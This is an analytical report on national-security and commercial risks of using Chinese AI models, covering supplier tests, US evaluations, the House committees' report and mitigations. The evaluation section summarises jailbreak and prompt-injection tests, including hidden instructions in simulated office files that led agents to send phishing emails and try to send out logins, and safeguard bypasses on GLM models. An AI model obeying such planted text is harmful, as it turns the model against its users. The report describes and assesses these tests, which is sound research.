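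Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreigners' access to China's best models too. Such reports are much weaker evidence than an order like the one Anthropic received, but China has the legal means to impose restrictions. In August 2020, while Trump was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, the Chinese government added recommendation algorithms to its list of technologies that need an export licence. ByteDance said it would comply, which gave Beijing a say in any sale. Officials could add model weights to the same list. That would let them stop Alibaba from publishing the next version of Qwen, though they couldn't recall copies that foreign companies already run.

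## How do analysts decide which AI suppliers are a risk?

In most assessments of an AI supplier, analysts consider which government has legal power over the supplier, who owns or controls it, how sensitive the customer's use is, and how the product performs in technical tests. These criteria can conflict. For example, Airbnb's copies of Qwen come from a developer under Chinese jurisdiction and handle fairly sensitive data, but they run on American servers. Officials will judge them a risk if they care most about jurisdiction, but may not if they care most about where data goes.

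### Jurisdiction, ownership and use in official rules

| Instrument | Jurisdiction | Ownership and control | Sensitivity of the use | Technical testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department technology rules | A list of "foreign adversaries" | Power over important decisions, even if unused | Infrastructure, sensitive data, number of users | Independent audits count in a product's favour |
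| US foreign-ownership reviews | The foreign country's record of espionage | The main test | Classified work | Little role |
| EU criteria for 5G suppliers | The country's laws and democratic checks | Links to a government | Critical parts of a network | Product quality and security practices |
| Czech warning on DeepSeek | Chinese law and politics | Little role | Systems vital to the country | How the products protect data |
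| Anthropic's rule for customers | Countries it doesn't serve | More than 50 per cent | Not considered | Not considered |

A 2019 executive order lets the US Commerce Department block transactions in foreign technology, including the use of software. The supplier must first have a link to a foreign adversary, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. It is enough that the company has its headquarters in one of these countries, or that an adversary has power over its important decisions, "whether or not exercised". Under the rules, special shares can be a source of that power. Officials must then find that the transaction poses an undue risk of sabotage or catastrophic damage, or an unacceptable risk to national security.

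In June 2024 the department used these rules to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States. Kaspersky had offered to let outsiders check its products, and complained that the department had relied on "theoretical concerns" instead of evaluating the products thoroughly. The department held that no inspection would remove the Russian government's power over the company. This is a coherent reason to put jurisdiction first, but it means that a supplier that fails on jurisdiction can pass only by moving to another country or selling itself.

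The Defense Department reviews the foreign ownership of American companies that want classified work. These companies must declare their foreign directors, foreign debts and any foreign holding of 5 per cent or more of their voting shares. If reviewers find a problem, they can often solve it by making the company put American citizens between the foreign owner and the secrets. CFIUS, which screens foreign investments, divides the risk into threat (what the foreign party could and would do), vulnerability (what the American business exposes) and consequence (how bad the result would be). The same division is useful for assessing suppliers, because a hostile government is a serious threat to a customer only if the product gives that government a way in.

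European governments agreed criteria for suppliers of 5G mobile networks in 2019 and 2020. The criteria, which name no country, cover a supplier's links to its government, the country's legal and democratic checks, the supplier's ownership and the government's ability to put pressure on the supplier. An American AI company would do better than a Chinese one on independent courts, but since the order to Anthropic in June 2026 it could hardly claim that its government cannot pressure it. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed extending such assessments from telecoms to other critical sectors.

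The Czech cyber agency looked more closely at how people use a model. In July 2025 it rated the threat from DeepSeek's products "high", citing weak data protection, the collection of details that could identify users, and China's legal and political system. The warning covers DeepSeek's apps, website and paid interface, but not open-weight models that an organisation runs locally without contacting DeepSeek's servers. Operators of critical systems must take the warning into account when they assess their own risks.

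The Czech exemption makes sense if the danger is that data will reach China, but it doesn't address slanted answers or hidden behaviour, which are part of the downloaded model. The American order to remove DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies went to the other extreme by including other companies' products built with DeepSeek's technology.

Anthropic applies an ownership test to its customers. In September 2025 it barred companies controlled by owners in countries it doesn't serve, including any company more than 50 per cent owned by firms headquartered there, wherever it operates. Anthropic argued that such customers could be legally required to share data or help intelligence services. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

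The rule is easy to apply, but it treats a Singapore subsidiary that translates menus the same as one that designs weapons. It also can't stop customers who hide who they are, as Anthropic's allegations against seven Chinese developers a year later suggest.

Ownership thresholds matter mostly for companies outside the country of concern. A Chinese state fund reportedly holds about a quarter of one per cent of DeepSeek, far below every threshold in these rules. But DeepSeek has its headquarters in Hangzhou, so it would fail the American jurisdiction test even if no state body owned any shares.

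### What the US government's tests of Chinese models found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, runs the most systematic official tests of Chinese models.

| Model and date of report | What CAISI tested | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Three DeepSeek models, September 2025 | Ability, cost, security and political answers, against four American models | 12 times more likely to obey malicious instructions; four times as many misleading party narratives |
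| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Ability, and political answers in four languages | Agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Ability and cost | About eight months behind the best American models |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Ability, security and safeguards | Resisted every public hijacking attack, but never refused to develop a cyberattack |
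| Kimi K3, July 2026, with a British institute | Hacking ability | Completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts |

In the first round, CAISI used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI also tested hijacking in a simulation, where planted text made some agents send phishing emails, run malicious software and try to send out login details.

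Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said CAISI's results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI was more cautious, warning that its measurements had "methodological limitations" and that it was not claiming any model was superior in general, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*. A model that is easy to hijack endangers the company using it, but the weakness doesn't show that a government wanted it there, or explain why a foreign model as secure as an American one would be dangerous.

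Hartford, who builds open models, correctly objected in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that CAISI's evaluation contained no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or stolen data. But CAISI ran downloaded copies on its own machines (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*), so the tests could not have shown what DeepSeek does with the data of people who use its app. The lack of such evidence is therefore not a reason to trust or distrust DeepSeek.

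Results like these also go out of date quickly. Ten months after the DeepSeek report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) described a Chinese model, made by Zhipu, that was much harder to hijack, so poor resistance to hijacking is evidently not a fixed property of Chinese AI. The testers gave agents a simulated office with invented emails, calendars and documents, and hid malicious instructions in them. None of the 31 publicly known attacks they considered succeeded against GLM-5.2. It also withstood attacks designed specifically for it better than other open-weight models did, though not as well as the leading American ones.

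GLM-5.2's safeguards were less consistent. It refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, but none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it that involved building a working cyberattack step by step. CAISI tested American models with the filters their developers add for the public, but tested GLM-5.2 with no added filters. This is realistic, because a company that hosts GLM-5.2 itself would get it without filters, but it doesn't show how the models would compare if the host added its own.

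CAISI's findings on cost also changed. In 2025 it reported that one American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified as GPT-5 mini, cost 35 per cent less than DeepSeek's best for similar results. The following spring, CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI deserves credit for publishing a result so awkward for Lutnick's argument, and for choosing its benchmarks before seeing the results. V4 Pro seemed about eight months behind the best American models on CAISI's benchmarks, but only about two months behind on those DeepSeek chose to report.

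The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) broadly agrees with CAISI about models' hacking ability. It put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the leading models, a smaller gap than it had measured for open-weight models released in 2025. The institutes' joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. The simulated network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so a real company would be harder to attack.

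A model's hacking ability is a different kind of risk from its developer's state ties. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, though CAISI had also judged the model unusually capable. Criminals anywhere can use GLM-5.3, as can people who defend computer systems, and this would be true even if Zhipu had no connection with the Chinese state.

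CNAS treats the Communist Party's direct use of AI as a separate risk from the spread of Chinese models and foreigners' dependence on them. It argues that analysts should judge what the models can do, not how far behind they are. This is good advice about hacking, since an attacker can still harm a bank with a model that is eight months old. But it doesn't help a bank decide whether to use a Chinese model to summarise its own meetings, because the bank would want to know where its data goes and whether the model behaves differently for certain customers. None of the five evaluations in the table tested for either.

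### The House report as an assessment

The joint report that two House committees published in November 2026, after seven months of work, is the fullest public attempt to combine all four tests. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the sources included company documents, written answers, internal evaluation records, classified briefings, private discussions with officials and academics, and advice from American AI developers. Some of those developers sell alternatives to the Chinese models, so they have an interest in the result.

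Airbnb's case mainly concerns customers' personal information. DoorDash's concerns dependence, at least on the one model that would be slow to replace. Anysphere's customers could not have applied any of the four tests, because they didn't know that Composer 2 contained a Chinese model. Bot Mutiny read about the first 20 of the report's 50 pages and found no allegation there that any of the three companies had broken a law.

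The committees call the three cases "illustrative, not exhaustive". They chose companies already known to use Chinese models, so the cases can't show how common such use is. The report's five main findings are based on different kinds of evidence.

| Finding | Evidence cited | How well the public can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models are widely used in the US but hard to track | Company records; 41% of the past year's downloads from the main public library | Downloads are public, but much actual use is invisible |
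| Price, flexibility and performance drive adoption | Company accounts; a ranking with six Chinese open models above the best American one | Largely public |
| Much Chinese progress comes from American models | An advisory from three US security agencies | The conclusion is public, but most of the evidence is not |
| Beijing uses open models to make others dependent | State policy, funding and licence terms | The documents are public, but the intention is partly inferred |
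| The risks are growing, and ordinary tests may miss them | Research on insecure code; tests of Zhipu's models | The tests are public, but the growth of risk is a forecast |

The finding about copying American models goes beyond what the advisory establishes. The agencies assessed that six leading Chinese developers had collected answers from American models on an industrial scale, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. If true, this is serious misconduct. But the government's awareness doesn't mean it ordered the collection, and the number of answers collected doesn't show how much of a model's ability came from them. The report also cites a Forbes estimate that American data-labelling companies earn about $500 million a year by selling training data to Chinese developers, so China bought some of what it is said to have "extracted".

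Decent evidence supports the claim about dependence. China's State Council, its cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and some new licences make large commercial users negotiate separate terms. An ordinary company might also introduce such terms once its free product became popular. But the committees don't need to prove a grand plan, because a customer who can't easily leave is exposed either way.

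The foreword cites a series of break-ins at South Korean banks in September and October 2026 as an early warning. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese-made hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. This is evidence that criminals or spies can misuse powerful open models, but not that a delivery company's DeepSeek-based software is safe or unsafe. The foreword would be clearer if it distinguished between these two risks.

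The classified briefings make the report harder to judge. Each main finding cites some public support, but readers can't tell how much of the committees' confidence came from secret material, or whether any of that material counts against the findings. The committees also held firm views from the start. In the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026), issued before the companies had produced their documents, they declared that the two companies' choices "threaten critical infrastructure Americans use every day". In the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), industry experts called the inquiry politically driven.

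The chairmen, like the newspaper's own editors, are politicians with an agenda, but the report includes facts that weaken its case, such as the benefit of American hosting and DoorDash's ability to drop most of its Chinese models almost at once. The facts about companies are probably the most reliable part of the report. The conclusion that they amount to a national danger depends on a prediction about what Beijing will do.

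### Acting on a forecast

The US Supreme Court considered such a prediction in *TikTok v. Garland*. In April 2024 Congress had passed a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The app had about 170 million American users. TikTok argued that the law violated free speech and that China was unlikely to demand users' data because the government had better ways to gather intelligence.

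On 17 January 2025 the court unanimously upheld the law. The justices assumed that it affected free speech but decided that the government's worry about data was unrelated to the content of the videos. The government therefore had to show that the law served an important interest and did not restrict substantially more speech than necessary. It did not have to show that China had already taken the data. The court accepted that lawmakers must sometimes "forecast future events" without complete evidence, and it found this forecast a reasonable inference from substantial evidence.

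That evidence concerned China's power to obtain Americans' data and its willingness to do so. ByteDance was subject to Chinese law, TikTok collected a lot of personal information, and China had spent years building large datasets about Americans. ByteDance had also admitted in 2022 that employees, some of them in China, had improperly accessed American journalists' TikTok data while trying to find the source of leaks. This showed that staff in China could access such data, but not that the Chinese government had asked for it. The US government had also submitted classified evidence, but the court said it relied only on the public record.

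The TikTok ruling would be a strong precedent for restricting DeepSeek's own app but a weak one for banning Airbnb's copies of Qwen, which send nothing to Alibaba. The justices did not rely on the government's other argument, that China might secretly manipulate what TikTok showed people, and they stressed that their decision was narrow.

Governments have good reason to act on forecasts because intelligence services hide what they collect. A government that waits for proof may get it only after the data has been copied, which can't be undone. Suppliers also become harder to remove over time, as American carriers found with Huawei. If a restriction turns out to be unnecessary, the government can lift it, although the supplier may not recover the customers it lost.

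This reasoning is hard for a supplier to refute because it rests on a forecast. Kaspersky could not prove that Russia would never ask it for data, and neither could ByteDance prove this about China. The reasoning also applies to far more suppliers than its American supporters probably want. The US government has an enormous intelligence service and can secretly obtain foreigners' data from American companies, so a European parliament could use the same argument against ChatGPT.

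Governments can also use a forecast to hide another motive. The Pentagon predicted that Anthropic might disable or poison Claude. One court accepted that a risk existed, while another saw punishment for criticism. Analysts can test a prediction by checking whether the government acts as if it believes it. President Trump declined to enforce the TikTok law for a year after the ruling, which is hard to reconcile with an urgent threat, although his administration was using the time to negotiate a sale. In January 2026 ByteDance handed the American business to a joint venture and kept 19.9 per cent, just below the law's limit of 20 per cent.

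Governments should sometimes act on forecasts, because otherwise they couldn't respond to spying until they caught someone. But the public should expect evidence of willingness to do harm as well as the power to do it, a remedy that fits the harm, and a hearing before an independent judge. The TikTok law did reasonably well on all three. A ban on every product that contains Chinese model weights, justified only by a fear of data collection, would fail because the remedy wouldn't fit the harm.

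### When a cheaper model stops being a saving

A business can treat the same problem as a calculation. All the euro amounts and breach probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose the Spanish holiday-rental firm saves €60,000 a year by using a cheaper foreign model on its developer's own servers. A breach that exposed guests' medical letters would cost the firm €6 million. The saving and the expected loss are equal when

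yearly probability of a breach = yearly saving ÷ cost of a breach = €60,000 ÷ €6,000,000 = 1 per cent.

If the cheaper model adds more than one percentage point to the yearly chance of a breach, the firm loses money on average. Only the added risk counts, because the more expensive supplier could suffer a breach too.

The cost of a breach, and so the break-even point, depends on the data involved. Changing the host mainly affects the probability of a breach, but it also affects the saving. Suppose the firm pays an extra €40,000 a year to run the model on its own servers, which cuts the saving to €20,000, and the added risk is 2 per cent a year when the developer hosts the model and 0.2 per cent when the firm does.

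| Data and cost of a breach | Break-even, developer hosts | Average yearly result at 2% | Break-even, firm hosts | Average yearly result at 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund requests without names, €600,000 | 10% | +€48,000 | 3.3% | +€18,800 |
| Guests' medical letters, €6 million | 1% | −€60,000 | 0.33% | +€8,000 |
| Travel plans of ministers and judges, €60 million | 0.1% | −€1,140,000 | 0.033% | −€100,000 |

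With these numbers, the firm should use the developer's service for anonymous refund requests, run the model on its own servers for medical letters, and not use the cheaper model at all for the ministers' travel plans. The supplier is the same in every row, so rating it simply "safe" or "risky" would be wrong for at least one kind of data.

Nobody knows the true probabilities, but the break-even point still shows how much certainty a decision requires. A manager can probably judge whether a 10 per cent yearly risk is plausible, but no amount of testing could show that a risk is below 0.1 per cent a year, or one breach in a thousand years. This is why armed forces and intelligence agencies tend to ban whole categories of supplier instead of estimating probabilities.

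The firm should also check that DeepSeek would save it money. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text. In the spring of 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $1.74 per million tokens read and $3.48 per million written, according to CAISI. The American model GPT-5.4 mini cost $0.75 and $4.50. A job that reads 10,000 tokens and writes 500, such as summarising a long complaint, would cost about 1.9 cents with DeepSeek and 1 cent with GPT-5.4 mini, if neither provider discounted repeated text.

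The calculation leaves out harm that the firm doesn't pay for. A guest whose medical history becomes public may suffer for years after the firm has paid its fine. The calculation also covers only breaches, so analysts would need separate estimates for a cut-off in service or a slanted answer from the AI.

Governments have a further reason to reach a different answer from the companies they regulate. If 1,000 firms each accept an added 0.2 per cent risk of a breach each year, and their breaches are unrelated, about two firms will suffer one each year, which a country can manage. If all 1,000 depend on the same model and a single hidden flaw would expose them together, the average is still two a year, but all 1,000 are breached at once, on average every 500 years. Each firm's own risk is 0.2 per cent in both cases, so its calculation does not change.

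## What reduces the exposure, and what does it cost?

A company can keep its prompts from a foreign developer and that developer's government by running an open-weight model on servers it trusts. It can also prepare for a cut-off by keeping its own copy of a model, which nobody can withdraw. Altered behaviour is harder to deal with, because moving a model to another server doesn't change how its developer trained it.

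### What Airbnb's arrangement protects against

Airbnb's customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models run on a service provider's American servers, according to Bot Mutiny, so none of the assistant's roughly 80,000 daily interactions with guests and hosts has to reach Alibaba. A Chinese official therefore couldn't get them by ordering Alibaba to hand them over, and Alibaba couldn't switch the assistant off. Airbnb also pays Alibaba nothing, so Alibaba has no contract to cancel or price to raise.

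But Alibaba also has no contractual duty to repair a flaw it discovers in the model, or even to warn Airbnb about it. It would have to tell a Chinese ministry within two days if China's rules on software vulnerabilities cover models.

The model's training is the main remaining risk. In their April letter, the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China listed manipulated and suppressed answers first among three "categories of severe risk". Open censorship matters little here because guests rarely ask a rental company about Tiananmen Square. A slanted or careless summary matters more, because an employee may rely on it to decide a refund.

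Checking the output helps only if faults are fairly common. Suppose a hidden fault spoils one answer in 10,000, which would be eight a day at Airbnb. A team that read 200 randomly chosen conversations every day would see a spoiled one about every 50 days, and might well mistake it for an ordinary error.

American hosting also doesn't keep the conversations from the US government, although Airbnb is an American company and would face that exposure with any model. The choice of model doesn't affect Airbnb's own dealings with foreign governments either. In 2020 the Wall Street Journal reported that Sean Joyce, a former deputy director of the FBI, had resigned as Airbnb's chief trust officer in 2019 because the company was sharing users' data with the Chinese authorities. Airbnb then had a rental business in China, which it closed in 2022.

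### Isolation, retraining and a second supplier

Airbnb can't disconnect its assistant completely, because the assistant has to read guests' messages and look up their bookings. But Airbnb can block the assistant's server from contacting anything except the few systems it needs, so that a compromised model would have nowhere to send a copy of a guest's passport. Airbnb can also limit what the model may do. Having it draft refunds for an employee to approve is less dangerous than letting it issue them, but the company then has to pay for the employee's time.

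Full isolation from the network is better suited to an intelligence agency or a hospital archive. It blocks network leaks and remote shutdowns, but it doesn't correct false summaries by the model. Staff also have to carry in every update by hand, and the model can't look anything up online.

Retraining is the only one of these technical measures that changes the model itself. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. Its experts identified about 300 censored subjects, and the company collected some 40,000 prompts about them. This worked on known subjects, but a customer can't write training examples for behaviour it hasn't discovered. Retraining can also weaken a model's safeguards, so the customer has to test the model again.

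A second supplier is the best protection against a cut-off. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) notes that two of America's most capable models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. A customer with a tested alternative could have switched within hours, but switching without one might have taken months.

The second model should come from a supplier that answers to a different government, or be an open-weight model that the customer has already downloaded. A European firm that replaces Anthropic with OpenAI is still exposed to the next order from the US government. A firm with two models has to keep its prompts and tests working on both, and if it uses two hosted services at once, two companies receive its customers' data. Sending both models a sample of the same requests also lets a person look into the cases where they disagree.

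Downloading a model lets a company keep its current service running but doesn't secure access to later models. In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) thinks China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain freely downloadable. If that is right, Airbnb could keep its present assistant running for years while competitors moved to better ones.

### Bans on government use

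Bans on government devices cause little disruption, because officials normally have other tools. In early 2025 Texas banned DeepSeek from state-issued devices, Australia ordered its federal bodies to remove the company's products, and Taiwan barred government agencies from using them. The Czech government followed that July. These bans stop officials from pasting confidential papers into DeepSeek's app on work devices, but they don't affect private phones or contractors' software.

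The main American ban in force, section 1532 of the defence act for the 2026 fiscal year, prohibits the Pentagon from using or acquiring AI systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The section names DeepSeek and High Flyer, the investment firm behind it. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) adds that contractors may not use these systems either, though the defence secretary can grant waivers case by case, for example for scientific research. The act also keeps DeepSeek out of the intelligence agencies, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*.

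Section 1532 applies according to a model's origin, so it covers even a copy on a Pentagon server with no internet connection. That makes sense if the department worries that a model's behaviour has been altered. Section 1513 of the same act applies regardless of nationality. It orders security standards for the Pentagon's use of AI, and these standards will become requirements in all relevant contracts, Lawfare reports.

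The narrower July 2026 order requires civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in June 2025, would ban Chinese AI across the federal government, with limited exceptions for research and counterterrorism, according to MarketBeat's *Bipartisan bill aims to block Chinese AI from federal agencies*. The House committees were still recommending such a ban in November 2026, so Congress had evidently not enacted one by then.

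Two newer bills take other approaches. One would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, and was advancing in September, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The other, a bipartisan Senate bill, would have the defence secretary create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, according to Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026). Any of these bills that Congress doesn't pass will lapse when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027.

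China has long had restrictions of its own. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal described a confidential 2022 directive, known as Document 79, that told state-owned companies to replace foreign software by 2027. Beijing appears to worry, much as Washington does, that a rival government could spy through foreign software or cut off access to it.

### What the House committees recommend

The House Homeland Security Committee's report makes 12 nonbinding recommendations under five headings: building an American alternative, knowing which models are running, sharing information about threats, punishing illicit copying of American models, and setting lasting rules with allies.

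According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the proposals would, with a few exceptions, bar federal agencies and contractors working for them from using Chinese models. They would also keep the models out of the riskiest operations in critical infrastructure. These restrictions would not affect Airbnb's customer support unless a regulator defined critical infrastructure very broadly. IANS reports that the chairmen also want more scrutiny of American firms that sell training data to Chinese developers.

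One of the most useful proposals may be an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product and where they came from. Programmers already use similar lists for ordinary software, so that when someone finds a flaw in a component, a company can quickly see which of its products contain it. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to give technical documentation to companies that build on those models, though it exempts many open models.

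The other measures depend on an inventory, though an inventory alone doesn't reduce any of the three harms. Under the Pentagon's ban, for example, Freshfields warns that contractors will have to investigate both where their AI comes from and who owns it. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* summarises a definition that also covers companies on certain government lists or under foreign influence. A contractor whose programmers used Cursor's Composer 2 might have broken such a rule without knowing that it contained a Chinese model.

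Inventories work only if suppliers know where their models came from and report it honestly. A small software firm may download a model that one developer adapted from Qwen and another renamed. An expert with both sets of weights can often show that the models are related, but a customer of a hosted service never sees the weights. A provenance standard, which the committees also recommend, could require each developer in the chain to record which model it started from, though this would expose careless suppliers more easily than dishonest ones.

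### The case against wider bans

A ban on publishing or downloading Chinese model weights would raise a constitutional problem that purchasing rules largely avoid. The US government can choose its own software, but the First Amendment protects what Americans publish and read. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the post office to hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code.

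Weights are a harder case, because nobody reads them to learn an idea. A judge might treat them as part of a machine, and no court seems to have settled the question. The government could also argue, as it did about TikTok, that its worry has nothing to do with the ideas anyone expresses. That argument would be weak if officials said they were banning Qwen because it repeats Chinese propaganda.

A president who acted without Congress would also face a limit in the emergency-powers law that presidents often use to block foreign trade, which exempts "informational materials". Federal judges relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when they stopped President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok.

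A ban would also be hard to enforce. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and argues that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. A ban on Chinese weights would presumably have to focus on big download sites and cloud companies. It might keep Qwen out of large corporations, but it wouldn't remove the copies people already have.

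Avoiding Chinese models has drawbacks for American companies. In their July letter to DoorDash, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), the committees accept that American companies have good commercial reasons to choose Chinese models. The best American open-weight model came tenth in the ranking the committees used. Chinese models aren't cheaper for every job, but a company that needs to adapt a model and run it privately has fewer good American options.

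Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that companies will always ignore security "in pursuit of a lower front end cost". His claim is the best argument for regulation, since a company doesn't pay for all the harm a breach does to its customers or the country. But it is too harsh on Airbnb, which took care to avoid the most obvious risk.

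A ban could also make some companies less safe. If the Spanish holiday-rental firm had to replace the Qwen model on its own servers with a hosted American service, it would no longer have to worry about Chinese training. But its guests' messages would go to another company, within reach of US intelligence, and the US government could cut off the service.

An American open-weight model as good as Qwen would avoid this trade-off, so the committees are right to put the American alternative first. It would also help foreign customers, because the US government could not switch off a copy already running in Spain. But someone would have to pay for it, since a developer earns little from customers who download a model for free.

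### Promises to resist

Some companies promise to fight government demands for their customers' data. In 2020 Microsoft promised to challenge every demand for the data of a European company or public body where Microsoft had legal grounds to do so. In April 2025 it promised to contest in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and to keep a copy of its code in Switzerland that European partners could use if it lost the case.

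These commitments are useful because officials can make a demand as broad as they like if nobody challenges it. But they don't change the law, so a company that loses in court must still comply, and a lawsuit may take longer than a customer can wait. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in two courts, but it still withdrew its models within hours of the June order.

Published figures on government requests for user data let outsiders notice trends, such as the rapid rise in requests to OpenAI, and embarrass a company later found to have hidden something. They don't protect the person whose chats an agency has requested. DeepSeek and Alibaba don't appear to publish comparable figures on Chinese demands, and Chinese law would forbid them to disclose intelligence work anyway. A Chinese service's promise to resist such demands therefore protects users much less than hosting the model elsewhere.

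### Nationally controlled AI

Some governments are paying for AI that foreign governments will find harder to control. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu et al., 2026) surveys the options, drawing partly on its authors' own work on two such models, Switzerland's Apertus and Singapore's SEA-LION. SEA-LION is designed for languages such as Burmese, Lao and Khmer, which many global models handle poorly. In November 2025 France and Germany announced a partnership with Mistral and the German software company SAP to provide AI for public administration, which would run in European data centres under a board of European nationals.

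Training a model is expensive, though perhaps less so than governments fear. The largest version of Apertus took about 6 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, the rate DeepSeek used in its published training cost for V3, that comes to about $12 million. Such figures usually cover only the final training run, not failed experiments, data or salaries. Lu and colleagues also note that leading developers often replace their models within a year, so the cost recurs.

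Adapting an existing model takes far less computing than training a new one. Singapore used about 76,000 chip-hours to adapt a version of Meta's Llama as large as Apertus, roughly one-eightieth of what training Apertus took. But an adapted model still reflects much of its original developer's training. In late 2025, Singapore's programme released a version of SEA-LION based on Qwen, which raises the same doubts about Chinese training as Airbnb's assistant.

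National models also depend on foreign hardware. For every model whose chips Lu and colleagues list, including Apertus and Mistral's largest, the chips came from Nvidia or Google. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have capped sales of advanced chips to most countries, including Switzerland and Singapore. The Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply. Such a cap wouldn't stop a model from running on chips its owner already had, but it could prevent the owner from training a competitive successor.

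Some "sovereign" cloud services still depend on American companies. In September 2025 SAP and OpenAI announced a service for German public employees, to run in German data centres operated by an SAP subsidiary. It would use OpenAI's model and Microsoft's cloud technology. German control of the building and staff should make it harder for an American agency to get the data, but the service would still need updates from both American companies.

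National control of AI also gives a government more power over its own citizens. Lu and colleagues count it as an advantage that the owner can keep a model's values consistent with national norms, set rules on political neutrality and audit the logs. A citizen might reasonably see these powers as dangers. People ask chatbots about their taxes, illnesses and immigration status, and their own government can usually do more with that information than a foreign one can. A ruling party could also use the service to slant what people learn about a scandal.

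Governments can reduce this danger by giving an independent body control of the service, keeping few logs and letting people use other models. Switzerland's public institutions published Apertus's weights and publicly described its training data, so outsiders can look for political interference. People also have to want to use the service, and Lu and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have 88 per cent of the market for business access to models. A national model therefore makes much more sense for sensitive public services and neglected languages than as a general replacement for the leading commercial models.

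### Measures against harms

The ratings below assume that each measure works as intended.

| Measure | Data access | Altered behaviour | Cut-off | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on government devices | Large reduction, for officials only | Some, in officials' own work | Little | Fewer tools for staff |
| Procurement ban | Large reduction for services hosted abroad | Some, if buyers can identify the model | Prevents dependence on the banned country, may increase it on others | Higher prices and origin checks |
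| Local hosting of open weights | Large reduction, except for the host's own government | None | Large reduction for the current version | Servers and engineers |
| Isolation from networks | Large reduction | Limits the damage only | Large reduction for the current version | Manual updates and weaker agents |
| Retraining | None | Some, for known problems | None | Repeated testing, possible loss of safeguards |
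| Second supplier | None, and may increase exposure | Little, though comparing answers helps | Large reduction, if it answers to another government | Keeping two systems ready |
| Nationally controlled AI | Less foreign access, more for the home government | Moves control to the home government | Some, but chips and updates may be foreign | Training, upkeep and public trust |
| Inventory of models | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect | Paperwork, and reliance on honest suppliers |
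| Company commitments | Some, where courts are independent | None | Little | Legal fees |
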